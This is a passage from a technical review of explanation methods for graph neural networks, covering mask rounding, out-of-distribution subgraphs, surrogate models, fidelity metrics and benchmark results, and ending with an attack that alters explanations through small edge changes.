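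| XPlore | One mask per prediction, rounded before each run | Weight on the distance from the original graph | No, but it counts changes exactly |
| RACE | Soft scores, then a search on the real model | Fewest edge types, then restores edges | No, but it counts deletions exactly |

None of these methods treats K as a hard limit during the optimisation. The budget penalty of Luo and colleagues applies only to the sum of soft values, and they left it out of their main experiments. The scan in RACE would be the easiest to adapt. It could delete edges in order of their soft scores until K remain, measuring the real loss at each step. This would meet the budget exactly, but a poor ordering would still produce a poor subgraph.

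## What is lost between the soft mask and the subgraph

An explainer can find a soft mask with low loss and still return a poor subgraph. Important and unimportant edges may have the same mask value, in which case keeping the edges with the highest values doesn't select the most important ones. Rounding the values to 0 and 1 can break up a combination of edges that the low loss depended on. The loss itself may also be misleading, because a GNN trained on ordinary graphs can make erratic predictions on tiny subgraphs and graphs with fractional edges.

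### Weak edges with high mask values

In a GNN with a single linear layer that adds up its messages, each edge adds a fixed amount times its mask value to the score. Raising an edge's mask value lowers the loss whether that fixed amount is 0.2 or 5, so without a size penalty the mask value ends at 1 in both cases. This is why, in the one-layer result of He, Rafiey and colleagues, the best subgraph contains every edge that pushes the score towards the predicted class, however slightly.

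A size weight λ restores some sensitivity to edge strength, so weak default penalties are part of the problem. If an edge adds c to the score and the predicted class currently has probability p, raising the edge's mask value lowers the cross-entropy at a rate of c(1 − p) and raises the size penalty at a rate of λ. The mask value therefore rises only if c is above λ/(1 − p). With p at 0.9, this threshold is 0.05 for PyTorch Geometric's default λ of 0.005 and 1 for a λ of 0.1.

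For deeper networks with two classes, He, Rafiey and colleagues prove what the best mask value is for a single edge when all other mask values are fixed. It is 1 if the score for the predicted class rises with the edge's mask value throughout the range from 0 to 1, and 0 if the score falls throughout that range, regardless of the size of the change.

The assumption is that the gradient never changes sign along the way. In the four-edge example, a and d always satisfy it, and b and c each satisfy it whenever the other's mask value is above zero. The assumption can fail when messages cross the same edge twice. Suppose an edge with mask value m adds 3m − 2m² to the score. Keeping the edge adds 1 and dropping it adds 0, so the edge is useful, but the gradient at m = 1 is −1. Gradient descent without a size penalty would settle at 0.75, while a rule based on the sign of the gradient in the whole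 graph would discard the edge.

He, Rafiey and colleagues compared GNNExplainer with that rule, which they call Positive Gradients. It computes the gradients once and gives an edge the value 1 if its gradient is positive and 0 otherwise. They measured agreement by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two masks have proportional values and 0 if they have no edge in common.

In the first task, each graph had 2,000 nodes, of which ten were red, ten were blue and the rest grey. A GNN with one linear layer predicted whether a node had more red or more blue neighbours. GNNExplainer and Positive Gradients had an average similarity of 0.998, which stayed the same when a third colour was added. This confirms the theory in the setting where it should hold best. But all red neighbours have the same features and add the same amount to the score, so the task cannot show how GNNExplainer treats edges of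 different strengths.

The second task used a four-layer GNN and random graphs of 1,000 nodes, 50 of them "infected". The GNN predicted each node's distance from the nearest infected one. The similarity of 0.847 is weaker evidence than it may look, because some of it may reflect how many edges had positive gradients. GNNExplainer took 100 steps of size 0.003, which could move a mask value from 0.5 to only about 0.57 or 0.43, so the values stayed nearly equal. A mask whose values are all equal has a similarity of 0.71 to any mask that keeps half of the edges, and 0.87 to one that keeps three-quarters.

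He, Rafiey and colleagues also tested the constant-sign assumption on real data, using three GNN architectures with one to five layers. They lowered each edge's mask value from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.05 and recorded whether its gradient changed sign. Few gradients changed sign in node classification, but almost all did in graph classification, which includes the molecular datasets. The proposition therefore mostly does not apply to the graph classification models.

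GNNExplainer's masks still resembled Positive Gradients in many of these cases. The proposed reason is that the size and entropy terms favour low mask values. If an edge has a negative gradient at 1, its mask value may start to fall and keep falling, even if the gradient would be positive nearer 0. This is a plausible interpretation of the results, but the paper does not prove it.

Losing information about each edge's strength matters most when the user keeps only the K highest mask values. Suppose 30 edges each add to the score and K is six. Because Adam raises all 30 mask values at about the same rate, their random starting values may largely determine which six edges are kept. Ranking the edges by the size of their gradients, or by the effect of deleting each one, avoids this.

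### Evidence against the prediction

A mask value of 0 can mean that an edge counts against the prediction or that it is irrelevant, and a reader cannot tell which from the mask. In the colour task, when a node has mostly red neighbours, GNNExplainer gives 0 to the edges from blue neighbours because they lower the score for "more red". It also gives 0 to the edges from grey neighbours, which have almost no effect on the score, because the size term lowers their mask values.

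With two classes, running GNNExplainer again with the other class as the target recovers the edges that the first mask dropped as counter-evidence. When He, Rafiey and colleagues subtracted the second mask from the first, the result had a similarity of 0.974 to the raw gradients.

In the four-edge example, the first run keeps a, b and c, and the second keeps d. Subtracting the second result from the first gives +1 for a, b and c and −1 for d. The signs are right, but a and d look equally important, although a changes the score by 2 and d by 1. The high similarity in the colour task probably depended on the edges having nearly equal strengths.

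With three or more classes, the user has to choose which rival class to explain. The score for the predicted class may also contain no counter-evidence. In the three-colour version of the task, edges from other colours no longer had negative gradients, because the GNN could learn separate evidence for each colour.

### What rounding does to a good mask

Suppose the mask values in the four-edge example can sum to at most 2. The best soft mask sets edge a to 1, edges b and c to 0.5, and edge d to 0. Its score is 1.55 and its loss is 0.192, which is lower than the loss of any two-edge subgraph.

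Keeping the two highest mask values gives {a, b} or {a, c}, because b and c are tied. Either pair has a loss of 0.313. The best pair is {b, c}, with a loss of 0.263, but no cut-off can return it because a has the highest mask value. A cut-off just below 0.5 gives {a, b, c}, which exceeds the budget, and one just above 0.5 gives {a}.

The soft mask does so well because giving edges b and c a weight of one half each adds 0.55 to the score. A hard mask can't split weight this way, and keeping only one of the two edges adds nothing.

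An entropy term penalises such half-values. At the default weight of 1, it adds 0.347 to the loss of this soft mask, bringing it to 0.539, so {b, c} now has the lower loss. But gradient descent that has already reached the soft mask is unlikely to end at {b, c}. If the mask values still sum to 2, any small difference between b and c will grow until one is 1 and the other 0. The explainer then returns {a, b} or {a, c} again instead of {b, c}.

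Qu and colleagues describe the gap in general by splitting the loss into two parts:

L(target, f(hard mask)) ≤ L(target, f(soft mask)) + L(f(soft mask), f(hard mask))

The explainer minimises only the first part on the right. In the four-edge example, with the score z as the output and absolute error as the measure, the target is 2.2. The soft mask misses it by 0.65, and rounding to {a, b} moves the score a further 0.55 away. These add up to 1.20, the error of {a, b}, while {b, c} has an error of 1.00.

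The split works for absolute error because absolute differences obey the triangle inequality, but not for every loss. With squared error, the two parts would be 0.42 and 0.30, which add up to less than the error of even the best pair.

Qu and colleagues point out that rounding might turn a mask value of 0.70 into 1 and one of 0.68 into 0. Each change may have a small effect, but a graph with hundreds of edges can have many.

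One possible fix is to round the mask and then test every swap of a kept edge for a dropped one. In the example, swapping a for c turns {a, b} into {b, c}. For 10 edges out of 50, a full round of swaps takes 400 runs of the model, almost as many as a greedy search. Testing only edges near the cut-off would take fewer runs, but it could miss cases like the example, where the edge to remove has the highest mask value.

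### Replacing edge masks with radii

Qu and colleagues designed RISE for GNNs that use the 3D positions of atoms. These models link every pair of atoms closer together than a cut-off distance, typically 5 or 10 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre). A small molecule can then have about 300 edges, most of which are not chemical bonds.

RISE gives each atom a radius of influence, and an atom sends messages only to atoms within its radius. The optimiser adjusts one radius per atom instead of one mask value per edge. Radii are naturally continuous, and every set of radii corresponds to an actual subgraph, so RISE has no mask to round at the end.

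The optimisation still needs some smoothing. An edge appears abruptly when a radius passes the distance to another atom, which leaves gradient descent with nothing to follow. RISE therefore gives each edge this weight during optimisation:

weight = 1/(1 + e^(−k(r − d)))

Here r is the sending atom's radius, d is the distance between the atoms and k is a large constant. The weight is close to 1 when the other atom is well inside the radius and close to 0 when it is well outside.

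Qu and colleagues say that RISE needs no relaxation, but edges near the boundary still have fractional weights. In their ethane example, a carbon atom has a radius of 1.532 Å and is 1.530 Å from the other carbon. With k at 100, the weight of this bond would be 0.55. Raising the weight to 0.99 would require a k of about 2,300, and the curve would then be so steep that most other edges had almost no gradient. De Sanctis and colleagues discuss a similar trade-off for masks that the explainer rounds before each run. They suggest a sigmoid that can become steeper during the optimisation.

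RISE also enforces its budget exactly. It divides a fixed total radius among the atoms, then multiplies each share by a number between 0 and 1, so the sum can never exceed the total. But the budget limits the total radius, not the number of edges. With SchNet, one of the GNNs tested, a limit of 30% of the original total radius left about 44% of the edges.

The method can't represent every subgraph, because an atom that keeps a long edge must also keep all its shorter ones. To justify this restriction, Qu and colleagues removed edges by length and measured SchNet's average error in predicting polarisability, which describes how easily an electric field distorts a molecule. Removing the longest fifth raised the error from 0.118 to 0.248, while removing the shortest fifth raised it to 0.739.

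The results of RISE itself were mostly better than GNNExplainer's, with one clear exception:

| GNN | Property | GNNExplainer: error (edges kept) | RISE: error (edges kept) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SchNet | Dipole moment | 2.972 (50.0%) | 0.596 (44.1%) |
| SchNet | Polarisability | 2.836 (50.0%) | 2.670 (44.6%) |
| DimeNet | Polarisability | 25.873 (29.9%) | 5.004 (25.2%) |
| DimeNet | Energy of the highest occupied orbital | 1.505 (39.8%) | 5.091 (37.6%) |

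It is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from avoiding thresholding, because RISE also favours short edges, which matter more to these models. Shortening the cut-off distance for all atoms may work better than either RISE or GNNExplainer, and it needs no optimisation. Removing the longest fifth of SchNet's edges gave an error in polarisability of only 0.248, compared with 1.430 when RISE kept 77% of the edges and 2.054 when GNNExplainer kept 80%. However, the 0.248 comes from a separate experiment, which may not be comparable.

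### Subgraphs unlike the training data

The average molecule in MUTAG has about 31 bonds, while a nitro group has two nitrogen–oxygen bonds. When a GNN is trained on whole molecules, its training data include no graphs with only two edges. If the GNN classifies the nitro group alone as non-mutagenic, the performance penalty will steer the explainer away from the correct answer.

In their MixupExplainer paper, Zhang and colleagues measured how far explanations lie from the training data by comparing the GNN's internal representation of each full graph with its representation of the correct explanation alone. The average cosine similarity was 0.962 on Tree-Cycles, 0.775 on MUTAG and 0.579 on BA-2motifs. The severity of the problem therefore varies by dataset, from minor on Tree-Cycles to serious on BA-2motifs.

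MixupExplainer places the explanation in a new background before running the model. It takes another graph b at random, removes b's own explanation, and attaches what is left to the explanation of the original graph a:

mixed mask = M_a + (A_b − M_b)

M_a and M_b are the two explanation masks, and A_b is the adjacency matrix of b. A few random edges join the two parts. The explainer compares the model's prediction on the mixed graph with its prediction on a.

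This raised the similarity to the full graph's representation from 0.579 to 0.901 on BA-2motifs and from 0.775 to 0.852 on MUTAG. PGExplainer's AUC for finding motif edges also rose from 0.679 to 0.920 on BA-2motifs, and GNNExplainer's rose from 0.539 to 0.612 on MUTAG. Across the datasets, gains in AUC correlated strongly with gains in similarity, which supports the idea that unfamiliar inputs were part of the problem.

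Zhang and colleagues prove that mixed graphs follow the distribution of the original data, but only if a graph's explanation and its background are independent. They are often not independent in molecules, because a functional group can attach only in certain places. Random connecting edges can also create bonds that no real molecule has.

The best setting also fits the stated idea poorly. A more general version of the formula multiplies both explanation masks by a weight, and the best weight on BA-2motifs was 0.1. At that weight, the explanation of a enters the mixed graph at no more than a tenth of its full strength, while b's explanation keeps at least nine-tenths. It isn't obvious why a graph that contains mostly b should be a good test of an explanation of a.

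Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Generating In-Distribution Proxy Graphs for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, object to the independence assumption and generate the background instead. Their method, ProxyExplainer, uses two autoencoders, which are networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. One reconstructs the explanation, and the other, which adds random variation, reconstructs the rest of the graph. The two outputs together form a proxy graph, and the explainer computes the penalty from the model's prediction for this proxy. Training alternates between the generator, which learns to make proxies that resemble the original graphs, and the explainer.

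The proxies were more realistic than the correct explanations alone. Chen, Zhang and colleagues compared graphs by how many neighbours their nodes had, their clustering and a summary of their overall structure, then added up the differences. On MUTAG, the total difference from the original graphs was 1.032 for the correct explanations alone and 0.317 for the proxies.

However, a realistic proxy can hide a bad explanation. If the explanation misses the nitro group, the group is in the rest of the graph, and a generator that reconstructs the rest well will reproduce it. The model then still predicts "mutagenic", so the penalty stays low. The random variation may disrupt the group often enough to prevent this, but the objective does not guarantee it.

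ProxyExplainer reached an AUC of 0.977 on MUTAG in its original tests, compared with 0.863 for MixupExplainer and 0.832 for PGExplainer. Chen, Ni and colleagues, who include three of ProxyExplainer's authors, later compared the same methods and reported 0.614 for ProxyExplainer, 0.799 for MixupExplainer and 0.533 for PGExplainer. They trained a new GNN for each of ten runs, whereas earlier researchers had usually trained a single GNN and varied only the explainer. Results from a single GNN may therefore be weak evidence of how a method will perform on another.

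### Fractional edges and a retrained model

MixupExplainer and ProxyExplainer make the input larger and more realistic, but its edges still have fractional weights. When a GNN is trained on molecules, every bond in the training data is either present or absent, so a bond with a weight of 0.3 is as far outside the training distribution as a two-edge molecule.

Chen, Ni and colleagues mapped the effect on BA-2motifs with a graph convolutional network trained on ordinary graphs. They gave all motif edges one weight and all other edges another, and measured the network's accuracy for each combination. Accuracy was high only when both weights were close to 1. The network classified one graph correctly without these weights, but misclassified it when the motif edges had a weight of 0.9 and the others 0.3, which is close to what a good explanation mask should look like.

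On MUTAG, the GNN could stay accurate even when the supposedly important edges had low weights and the others had high ones. Chen, Ni and colleagues suggest that the model relies on spurious background structures. Alternatively, the reference explanations for MUTAG, which are disputed, may be incomplete.

Their method, STORE, trains a second GNN that can handle fractional weights and explains that one instead. This surrogate takes the place of the original model from then on:

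```
train an explainer on the original GNN
repeat up to 3 times:
    for each training graph, select the explainer's top edges
        (90% of the edges in round 1, then 70%, then 50%)
    make a copy of the graph with random edge weights:
        higher on average for the selected edges, lower for the rest
    train the surrogate on the original graphs and the weighted copies
    train a new explainer on the surrogate
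```

If the average weights of the selected and unselected edges differ by 0.5, the selected edges have weights of about 0.75 and the others about 0.25, with very little overlap. Starting with 90% of the edges keeps the first masks close to ordinary graphs, where the GNN is still reliable. After retraining, accuracy was high over a much wider range of weights, including when only the explanation edges had high weights.

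The effect on explanations varied widely. These are some of the AUCs for graph convolutional networks, averaged over ten runs:

| Explainer | Dataset | Without STORE | With STORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGExplainer | MUTAG | 0.533 | 0.774 |
| PGExplainer | BA-2motifs | 0.672 | 0.758 |
| ProxyExplainer | BA-2motifs | 0.729 | 0.812 |
| ProxyExplainer | MUTAG | 0.614 | 0.615 |
| GNNExplainer | BA-2motifs | 0.515 | 0.528 |
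| GNNExplainer | Benzene | 0.604 | 0.595 |
| MixupExplainer | MUTAG | 0.799 | 0.783 |

Average AUC was higher with STORE in 23 of the 25 combinations of five explainers and five datasets, and in 23 of 25 with a second GNN architecture. This consistency is better evidence for STORE than any single result, because many of the gains are small compared with the variation between runs. PGExplainer's score on MUTAG had a standard deviation of 0.272 without STORE and 0.189 with it. If the runs were independent, its gain of 0.241 is a little over twice the standard error, so the gain is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. GNNExplainer's gain of 0.013 on BA-2motifs could easily be chance.

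In an ablation of STORE, Chen, Ni and colleagues also trained surrogates on random edge weights, without regard to the explainer's choices. PGExplainer's AUC was then 0.631 on BA-2motifs and 0.513 on MUTAG, slightly lower than with no surrogate. Random weights should have helped if unfamiliar fractional weights were the whole problem, so STORE's benefit seems to depend on giving higher weights to the edges that the first explainer selected.

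The procedure is somewhat circular because training on these weighted copies encourages the surrogate to rely on the selected edges, and the next explainer then detects that reliance. Repetition refines the first selection if it is mostly right, but could make the surrogate rely on the wrong edges if it isn't. The 90% selection in the first round reduces this risk because it will usually include the correct edges.

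### Does explaining the surrogate explain the original?

The user wanted to know why the original GNN made its prediction, but STORE explains a different GNN. Chen, Ni and colleagues answer this objection with a proof and measurements.

The proof covers tasks with two classes and says that the original and the surrogate share the same explanations, with probability 1, if three conditions hold:

- Both models are nearly as accurate as any model could be.
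- The correct explanation of each graph is unique.
- Explanations are stable, meaning that if the explanation of one graph also occurs in a second graph, it is the explanation of the second graph too.

A molecule with two nitro groups has no unique explanation if either group is enough for the label. A planted motif may not be the only explanation either. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) tested a GNN that had learned to recognise houses and found that a square or a triangle alone also led to the correct prediction in nearly all cases, so the house is only one of several candidate explanations. As *GNNInterpreter* notes, comparing an explanation with just one correct answer can make a good method look bad when there are several.

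Stability fails on BA-2motifs if an explanation is a set of edges. The house contains the five-node cycle, so the cycle would have to be the explanation in both classes.

The theorem is informative only when both models are close to the best achievable accuracy, and this condition is also hard to meet. On Fluoride-Carbonyl, the relevant chemical groups should in principle determine the label, but the original GNN classified only 75.0% of test molecules correctly and the surrogate 75.2%.

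Even where all three conditions hold, the result implies that any two sufficiently accurate models have the same explanations, so it describes the task more than the particular GNN. That limits its usefulness, because people often want explanations to find out whether a model has learned a shortcut instead of the intended pattern, and the theorem assumes much of the answer.

The measurements bear more directly on the objection. They compare the two models on unweighted test graphs:

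| | BA-2motifs | MUTAG | Fluoride-Carbonyl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same prediction | 93.5% | 80.3% | 82.8% |
| Expected if the models' errors were unrelated | 87.0% | 65.5% | 62.6% |
| Explanation edges in common | 89.7% | 76.8% | 84.4% |

The two models agree much more often than unrelated models would, but on MUTAG they still disagree on one molecule in five. For those molecules, the surrogate's explanation explains a prediction that the original never made. The disagreement is unsurprising because the surrogate trains on the true labels, and its loss doesn't reward copying the original's mistakes. Training it on the original's predictions would probably make the two agree more often.

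The shared explanation edges are harder to interpret, because the overlap expected by chance depends on how many edges each explanation keeps. If each kept half of the graph, two random selections would share 50% of their edges on average. A useful comparison would be a second GNN trained normally from a different random start. If its explanations overlapped with the original's as much as the surrogate's do, the surrogate would be no closer to the original than any other competent model.

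A user of STORE can at least discard the explanations of graphs on which the surrogate and the original GNN disagree. For the other graphs, running the original GNN on the proposed subgraph tests the explanation on the right model, but it again gives that model an input unlike its training data, the problem that led to the surrogate. The edges no longer have fractional weights, but the subgraph is still much smaller than the training graphs.

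## Testing whether the subgraphs explain the model

An explanation can be bad because the explainer solved its optimisation problem poorly, or because even the best solution doesn't show what the model relies on. These two faults need different tests. On GraphMask's star-shaped graphs, exhaustive search solved the size-constrained problem exactly but still missed five-sixths of the edges the model counted.

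Testing the solver is easier. The user runs the original model on the final subgraph, after thresholding, and compares the loss with the lowest loss and the average loss among subgraphs of the same size. In the four-edge example with a budget of two, the best pair has a loss of 0.263, and the average over the six possible pairs is 0.973. An explainer that returns {a, b}, with a loss of 0.313, closes 93% of the gap between the average and the best. On large graphs, the user can compare against the best subgraph that any available method finds instead of the optimum.

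Finding out what the model relies on is harder, and every test for it rests on an assumption that can fail.

### Agreement with planted motifs

Suppose a designer planted edges a, b and c as the motif, with edge d as background, and an explainer scores them 0.9, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6. The AUC is the chance that a motif edge outranks a background edge. Edges a and c outrank d but b does not, so the AUC is 2/3.

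This test assumes that the model uses the whole motif and nothing else. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, argue that this assumption often fails. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises their reasons, including that a model can ignore a motif completely. If every graph contains either a house or a grid, the model can detect only houses and predict "grid" by default, using the constant term in its output layer. An explainer that does not highlight the grid is then correct, but AUC penalises it.

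A model may also use only part of a motif. Suppose it recognises a house by the triangle that forms the roof, and an explainer gives the triangle's three edges a score of 1 and every other edge 0. The other three edges of the house tie with the background, and a tie counts as half, so the AUC is 0.75 rather than 1, even though the explainer has found exactly what the model uses.

A method can score well without examining the model. If the motif always surrounds the node being explained, returning the nearest edges will recover much of it. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022), which introduced the GraphXAI benchmark, adds that even random nodes or edges can recover the correct explanation in some datasets. A poorly trained GNN is a further problem because it may not have learned the motif.

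Faber and colleagues propose three artificial datasets, called infection, community and saturation, that avoid these problems. In the infection dataset, the label is again the distance to the nearest infected node, and the correct explanation is the shortest path to that node. A model can hardly get the distance right without using that path. But a distance of three also means that no infected node is closer, which the path doesn't show.

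### Fidelity: keeping and removing the subgraph

Fidelity scores need no planted motif. *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) gives the usual definitions, where P is the probability of the class being explained:

Fid+ = P(G) − P(G without S), which should be high

Fid− = P(G) − P(S), which should be low

Fid+ measures necessity and Fid− measures sufficiency. The characterisation score combines them as the harmonic mean of Fid+ and 1 − Fid−. For the four-edge example, the scores are:

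| Subgraph | Fid+ | Fid− | Characterisation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | 0.350 | 0.169 | 0.493 |
| {b, c} | 0.400 | 0.132 | 0.548 |
| {a, b} | 0.781 | 0.169 | 0.805 |
| {a, b, c} | 0.781 | −0.061 | 0.900 |
| whole graph | 0.631 | 0 | 0.774 |

The whole graph scores higher than both {a} and {b, c}, although returning it explains nothing. Zheng and colleagues call this insensitivity to size an inherent limitation of fidelity scores. A fair comparison therefore needs explanations of equal size and a single model. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) points out that scores based on a model's raw outputs become unreliable across models with different output scales.

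Tan and colleagues provide some evidence for such scores. On the three of their datasets that have reference explanations, their combined score for sufficiency and necessity correlated positively with F1 and accuracy. This suggests that the scores can rank methods sensibly when the model uses the motif, but it doesn't show how the scores behave when the model doesn't use it.

### Fidelity against size

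Instead of choosing one size, the user can delete edges in the explainer's order and plot the probability after each deletion. A faster fall is better. In the four-edge example, two orders give:

| Edges deleted | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order a, b, c, d | 0.900 | 0.550 | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.269 |
| Order b, c, a, d | 0.900 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.119 | 0.269 |

The second order looks better after one deletion and much worse after two, so a comparison at one size can be misleading. The reverse version starts with an empty graph and adds the highest-ranked edges first. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022) calls the adding version Fidelity+ and the deleting version Fidelity−, which roughly reverses the names above.

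A curve can test only nested subgraphs, because each point adds or deletes one edge. It also relies on the model giving sensible predictions when most of the graph is gone. Deleting the last edge in the example raises the probability from 0.119 to 0.269, which is just the model's default for an empty graph.

### Robust fidelity

Zheng and colleagues make smaller changes to the test graphs, so that they stay similar to the graphs the model was trained on. For robust Fid+, they delete each edge of the explanation with a probability of 10% instead of deleting them all. For robust Fid−, they keep the explanation and delete each of the other edges with the same probability. They average the results over 50 random draws. Their method resembles RDT-fidelity, which randomises features instead of edges.

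For {b, c} in the four-edge example, the probability falls by 0.400 if either edge disappears, which happens in 19% of draws. Robust Fid+ is therefore 0.19 × 0.400 = 0.076. It is 0.035 for {a} and 0.075 for {a, b}. Ordinary Fid+ is almost twice as high for {a, b} as for {b, c}, but robust Fid+ is about the same for both because its draws rarely delete more than one edge at once.

To test the scores, Zheng and colleagues started with the planted motif, removed some of its edges, and added some from the background. They then measured how well each score tracked the distance from the original motif. A correlation of −1 is ideal for Fid+:

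| Model and dataset | Fid+ | Robust Fid+ |
|---|---|---|
| GCN, Tree-Cycles | 0.229 | −0.990 |
| GCN, MUTAG | −0.190 | −1.000 |
| GIN, MUTAG | −1.000 | −1.000 |
| GIN, Tree-Grid | 1.000 | 1.000 |

GCN stands for graph convolutional network, and GIN for graph isomorphism network, an architecture that sums its messages. Robust Fid+ had a correlation of −0.990 or stronger in seven of the eight combinations tested, a large improvement. However, Zheng and colleagues calculated the correlation separately at each level of added background edges, then averaged the results. The results therefore show that the score detects missing motif edges, but not whether it penalises unnecessary edges.

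The test also assumes that the model relies on the motif. Every fidelity score failed for GIN on Tree-Grid, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to GIN generalising poorly on that dataset. But this GIN may have used something other than the grid, in which case the scores may have been right.

Robust fidelity can underrate explanations that contain redundant evidence. Suppose a molecule has two nitro groups, either of which is enough for the prediction, and the explanation contains both, with two bonds each. Deleting all four bonds changes the prediction, but deleting each bond with 10% probability breaks both groups in only 0.19², or 3.6%, of draws. The explanation would score near zero even though it contains all the evidence.

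### Removing edges and retraining

Another way to avoid testing the model on unfamiliar graphs is to retrain it. The evaluator removes the top-ranked edges from every graph, retrains the model and measures how much accuracy it loses. If accuracy falls from 95% to 70% after removing the explainer's top tenth of the edges, but only to 93% after removing a random tenth, the explainer has found edges with information that the rest of the graph cannot replace.

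In *GInX-Eval*, Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023) fine-tune the model instead of training it from scratch. They compare explainers with three references: random scores, the planted explanation, and its inverse, which ranks the planted edges last. These references show whether the test itself works on a dataset, since removing the planted edges should reduce performance the most.

Retraining changes what the test measures. The new model may use evidence that the original never used, so accuracy can stay high even if the explainer found every edge the original relied on. Removing edges can also leave new clues to the label. For example, deleting the two nitrogen–oxygen bonds of a nitro group leaves both oxygen atoms isolated, and the retrained model could learn to recognise mutagens by those atoms.

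### Scoring explanations by generalisation

In *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026) propose a different use of retraining. They reason that if an explanation captures the true cause of the label, a model guided by it should do better on unfamiliar data.

One test divides a dataset into four parts by some property, such as molecular weight, and trains a GNN on one part. It reduces each explainer's output to its most common connected pattern and marks the nodes that match it. A new GNN then trains on the same part, with a penalty on its sensitivity to unmarked nodes. The explainer's score is the new GNN's percentage gain in accuracy over the first GNN on the other parts, so a rise from 0.70 to 0.735 is a score of 5%.

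The experiments covered eight explainers, four datasets and four architectures, with 11,200 trained models in total. Guidance from the reference explanations gave positive scores in all 32 main comparisons, ranging from 0.01% to 10.58%. But each score is the best of three test parts, which inflates it. If guidance had no effect and the three results were independent, the best would still be positive seven times out of eight. Chance alone is unlikely to make all 32 scores positive, but the true gains are probably smaller than reported.

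The results for actual explainers are harder to interpret. On MUTAG, most scored above zero but well below the reference explanations. On an artificial dataset with planted triangles, many scored exactly zero because their most common pattern was a path of three nodes. This path matched almost everywhere and left no nodes to penalise, so these scores reflect the pattern-matching step more than the explainer.

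This proposal also differs from the other tests because explanations score well for finding what determines the label, whereas someone auditing the GNN needs to know what the GNN used. If the GNN relies on a misleading background pattern, a faithful explanation should highlight that pattern, but it would score poorly because guiding a new model towards the pattern would hurt generalisation.

### What the comparative studies found

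Random edges are an important baseline. *Probing GNN Explainers* (2021) compared nine methods, including random ones, on nine real datasets, keeping the top 25% of edges or features. According to a summary of the results by He, Rafiey and colleagues, existing methods struggled on some datasets to preserve the model's behaviour better than random edges did.

He, Rafiey and colleagues also draw on two other comparisons. They cite GraphFramEx, which uses the characterisation score, for the point that simple gradients often beat more sophisticated methods. The other comparison, by Longa and colleagues, found that GINs are substantially harder to explain than GCNs, the architecture on which researchers test most explainers. GraphXAI's own experiments show that leading explainers fail when the correct explanation is large.

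Newer benchmarks give similar results. *Measuring What Matters* (Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues, 2026) tested eight explainers on ten tasks, generating about two million explanations. No method was consistently best, and several popular ones gave stable explanations that fitted the model's behaviour poorly. Input×Gradient, which multiplies each input by its gradient, matched or beat more complex methods. But in the generalisation test on MUTAG, it had negative scores for two of the four training parts, so the ranking depends on the test.

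Nerini and colleagues measure faithfulness with a score they call pertinence. To compute it for edges, they delete the edges in the explainer's order until the label changes, then take the share of steps at which the probability is strictly lower than under a random order. In the four-edge example, the order a, b, c, d changes the label after two deletions, and no order does so sooner. Yet its average score against all possible orders is only 0.46, partly because ties count as failures. Ties should matter less on large graphs, where a random deletion usually removes an irrelevant edge.

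Gradients can match an elaborate method and still be unreliable. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning*, tested twelve graph-learning methods and used gradients to select the edges behind their predictions. Those edges supported the prediction better than random edges did for only a few of the methods.

The practical lesson is to run gradients and random edges first, since both cost almost nothing.

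### Equal outputs from different causes

Any explainer that searches for a subgraph with the same prediction as the whole graph can find one that leads to that prediction for a different reason. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Faithful and Consistent Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, call this a spurious explanation. They say it can arise because the subgraph is so unlike the training data that the model's output is unreliable, or because the subgraph triggers a different rule inside the model.

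They illustrate the problem with a GNN that classifies sentences by sentiment. One sentence is a prediction that a film won't win any Academy Awards but will win some hearts, and the GNN labels it positive. GNNExplainer highlighted "definitely win some hearts" in one run and "win academy awards" in another. The second phrase sounds positive by itself, but the sentence negates it.

The proposed remedy is to compare internal representations as well as outputs:

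minimise cross-entropy + λ · (distance between the representations of S and G, summed over layers)

Here λ weights the new term rather than size. The simple version uses squared distance. A second version groups the representations of other graphs into about 20 clusters and describes S and G by their distances from the cluster centres, so the comparison depends on differences that matter across the dataset.

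Suppose the four-edge model computes 2a, 2.2bc and d separately before combining them. The whole graph gives the values 2, 2.2 and 1, while {a} gives 2, 0 and 0, and {b, c} gives 0, 2.2 and 0. The final scores of {a} and {b, c} are close, at 1 and 1.2, but their internal values are very different. The squared distance from the whole graph's values is 5.84 for {a}, 5.00 for {b, c} and 1.00 for {a, b, c}. Matching representations therefore favours including both sources of evidence. It also favours including d, as it would any edge that affects the representation but not the prediction.

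The cluster version raised PGExplainer's AUC on MUTAG from 83.7% to 94.5% and GNNExplainer's on Tree-Grid from 86.2% to 92.4%. These gains are still meaningful only if the planted or presumed explanations are correct.

Zhao, Luo and colleagues ran a more direct test using a deliberately biased model. They built graphs from three types of background and three types of motif, where the motif determined the label. They trained one GNN on graphs with no link between background and motif, and another on graphs where certain backgrounds usually came with certain motifs. A good explanation of the biased GNN should put less weight on the motif. PGExplainer's AUC for motif edges rose slightly, from 0.711 for the unbiased GNN to 0.748 for the biased one. With matched representations, it fell from 0.795 to 0.266.

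The aligned explainer clearly detected a change that the original missed. But 0.266 may overstate the bias, because it means that most motif edges ranked below background edges. The biased GNN still classified 76.5% of graphs correctly when the background was uninformative, whereas relying on the background alone would have given about 33%, so it must have used the motif much of the time.

### Small changes to the graph

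*Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2024) shows that an attacker can change an explanation without changing the prediction. In the paper's example, a GNN correctly flags a social media user as malicious, and the user adds links to ordinary accounts. The explainer may then identify those accounts as the reason for the flag.

The attack adds or deletes a few edges, but it must keep every edge of the original explanation, leave the prediction correct and leave the distribution of neighbour counts similar. It estimates which changes would most reduce the mask values of the original explanation, tries different mixes of additions and deletions, and picks the mix that changes the explanation most.

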